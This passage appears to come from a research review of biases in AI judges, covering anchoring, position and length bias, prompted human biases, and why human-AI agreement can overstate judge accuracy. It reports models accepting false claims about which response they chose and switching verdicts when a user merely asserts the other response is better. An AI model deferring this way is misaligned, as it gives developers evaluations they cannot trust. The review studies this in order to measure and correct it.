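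Neither of two simple remedies reduced the total effect on that second text. The drop was 0.43 points with the normal prompt, 0.46 with an added instruction to ignore earlier scores, and 0.63 with an added instruction to reason step by step. This kind of warning worked better in a separate test, where GPT-4.1 sorted messages into three categories after seeing a wrong label. The wrong label lowered accuracy from 76 to 68 per cent without the warning, but only to 74 per cent with it. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is safer.

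### Telling a judge that it chose the other response

Wu followed up the study of people who missed swapped choices by testing fifteen AI models. Each model chose one response from each of up to 200 pairs and gave its reasons. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other response, for example with "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with the swap in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six did so in 4 to 33 per cent.

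The models had an advantage over the people because their original answers were still in the conversation. Wu made the test harder by having them first state a choice without reasons. Four models then accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still rejected it almost every time.

Wu thinks the models that got worse had been comparing the statement with their earlier reasoning instead of monitoring their own preferences. But even without that reasoning, the conversation still contained the letter they had chosen, so they can't have accepted the statement because they forgot their choice, as people may. They may have deferred to the user, or judged the pair again and chosen differently.

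Models clearly deferred in another condition, where Wu correctly stated what the model had chosen but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models for which this test ran correctly, the median switching rate was 91.4 per cent. Some switches could be reasonable when two responses are close, but Wu gave no argument for switching. The review screen proposed earlier for annotators could therefore fail with AI judges, because a judge might treat being told that its scores and choices conflict as a request to change its answer.

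### Position, length and famous experiments

Newer judges are less likely to favour a response because of its position. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that this bias has almost disappeared from judges released in 2026. Norman and colleagues found more variation among judges. On their measure, where 0 means no bias and 0.5 means always choosing the same side, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. Without ties, 0.083 would mean a split of about 58 to 42, more lopsided than the annotators' choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

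Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a position bias above 0.10 although their test-retest reliability was above 0.95. They were consistent but biased, like an annotator who always clicks on the left. High reliability was also easy to achieve, because Norman and colleagues used a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer almost every time.

Checks with an obvious answer can miss the bias too. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models never chose a dominated option in 1,260 comparisons. But when the options involved a trade-off, they chose the same position after a swap in 14 per cent of cases, rising to 42 per cent when the options were about equally good. (Some of this may be guessing, which alone would give 50 per cent.)

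The evidence on length bias is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts in any of their 21 judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a verbosity bias in all five of its 2026 judges. It tested whether verdicts changed after a rewrite. Comparing ordinary responses can hide the effect of length, because responses of different lengths also differ in quality.

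Some human biases appear in a model only when the prompt names them. Bose tested the framing effect, in which people prefer a sure option when a problem describes gains but a gamble when it describes losses. The share of gpt-oss-120B's answers that chose the sure option differed between the two versions by about 2 percentage points when the prompt didn't name the effect and by 62 points when it did, compared with about 50 points in people. The model never showed a meaningful sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, which is strong in people. Asking a model to play a biased annotator may therefore reproduce descriptions of the bias from its training data rather than show how the model judges responses.

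AI judges, like people, are sensitive to style and to the design of the task. They also show anchoring, but in a different form. Their position bias depends heavily on the model, and the one model tested for sunk cost bias seems not to have it. Most of the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ.

| Study | Models tested as judges or respondents |
|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 3B and 72B |
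| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini |
| Reiter and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3, Mistral Medium 3.5 |
| Bose (anchoring, framing, sunk cost) | gpt-oss-120B |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Wu | Claude Haiku 4.5, Command A, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Mistral Large and Small 24B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B and 32B |

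### When people and AI judges agree

Developers usually validate an AI judge by checking how often it agrees with people. If a person and a judge each pick the better of two responses 80 per cent of the time and make independent errors, both will be right in 64 per cent of cases and both wrong in 4 per cent, so they will agree in 68 per cent. If both instead always pick the longer response, and the longer one is better 60 per cent of the time, they will agree every time even though each is right less often. *AltRA-Test* (2026) acknowledges that shared errors limit every test that uses human labels as the reference.

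Ghafouri and colleagues argue that high agreement between an AI judge and human labels is meaningless if the labels are non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no preference. Such agreement can arise when these people follow some cue, such as length or confidence, and the judge follows it too. It can't arise if their answers are purely random, because no judge could agree with them more often than chance allows.

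Norman and colleagues' results show that a judge's agreement with people can reveal little about its accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 matched human preferences 84.1 and 84.8 per cent of the time on one benchmark, but scored 66.4 and 95.6 per cent on another, where the labels recorded which response was objectively correct. The benchmarks contain different questions, but a developer who looked only at the first would have had almost no reason to prefer either judge.

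Adding more AI judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

These ten judges are equivalent to 10/2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. Even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five. The errors of the most accurate judges were even more strongly correlated, including between judges from different companies.

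Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared mistakes. Where no trusted answer exists, a developer can change one feature at a time, as in the earlier tests of reward models, and compare how people and the judge react. If both prefer a condolence letter when the only change is added padding, their agreement on other letters may also come from a shared preference for length.
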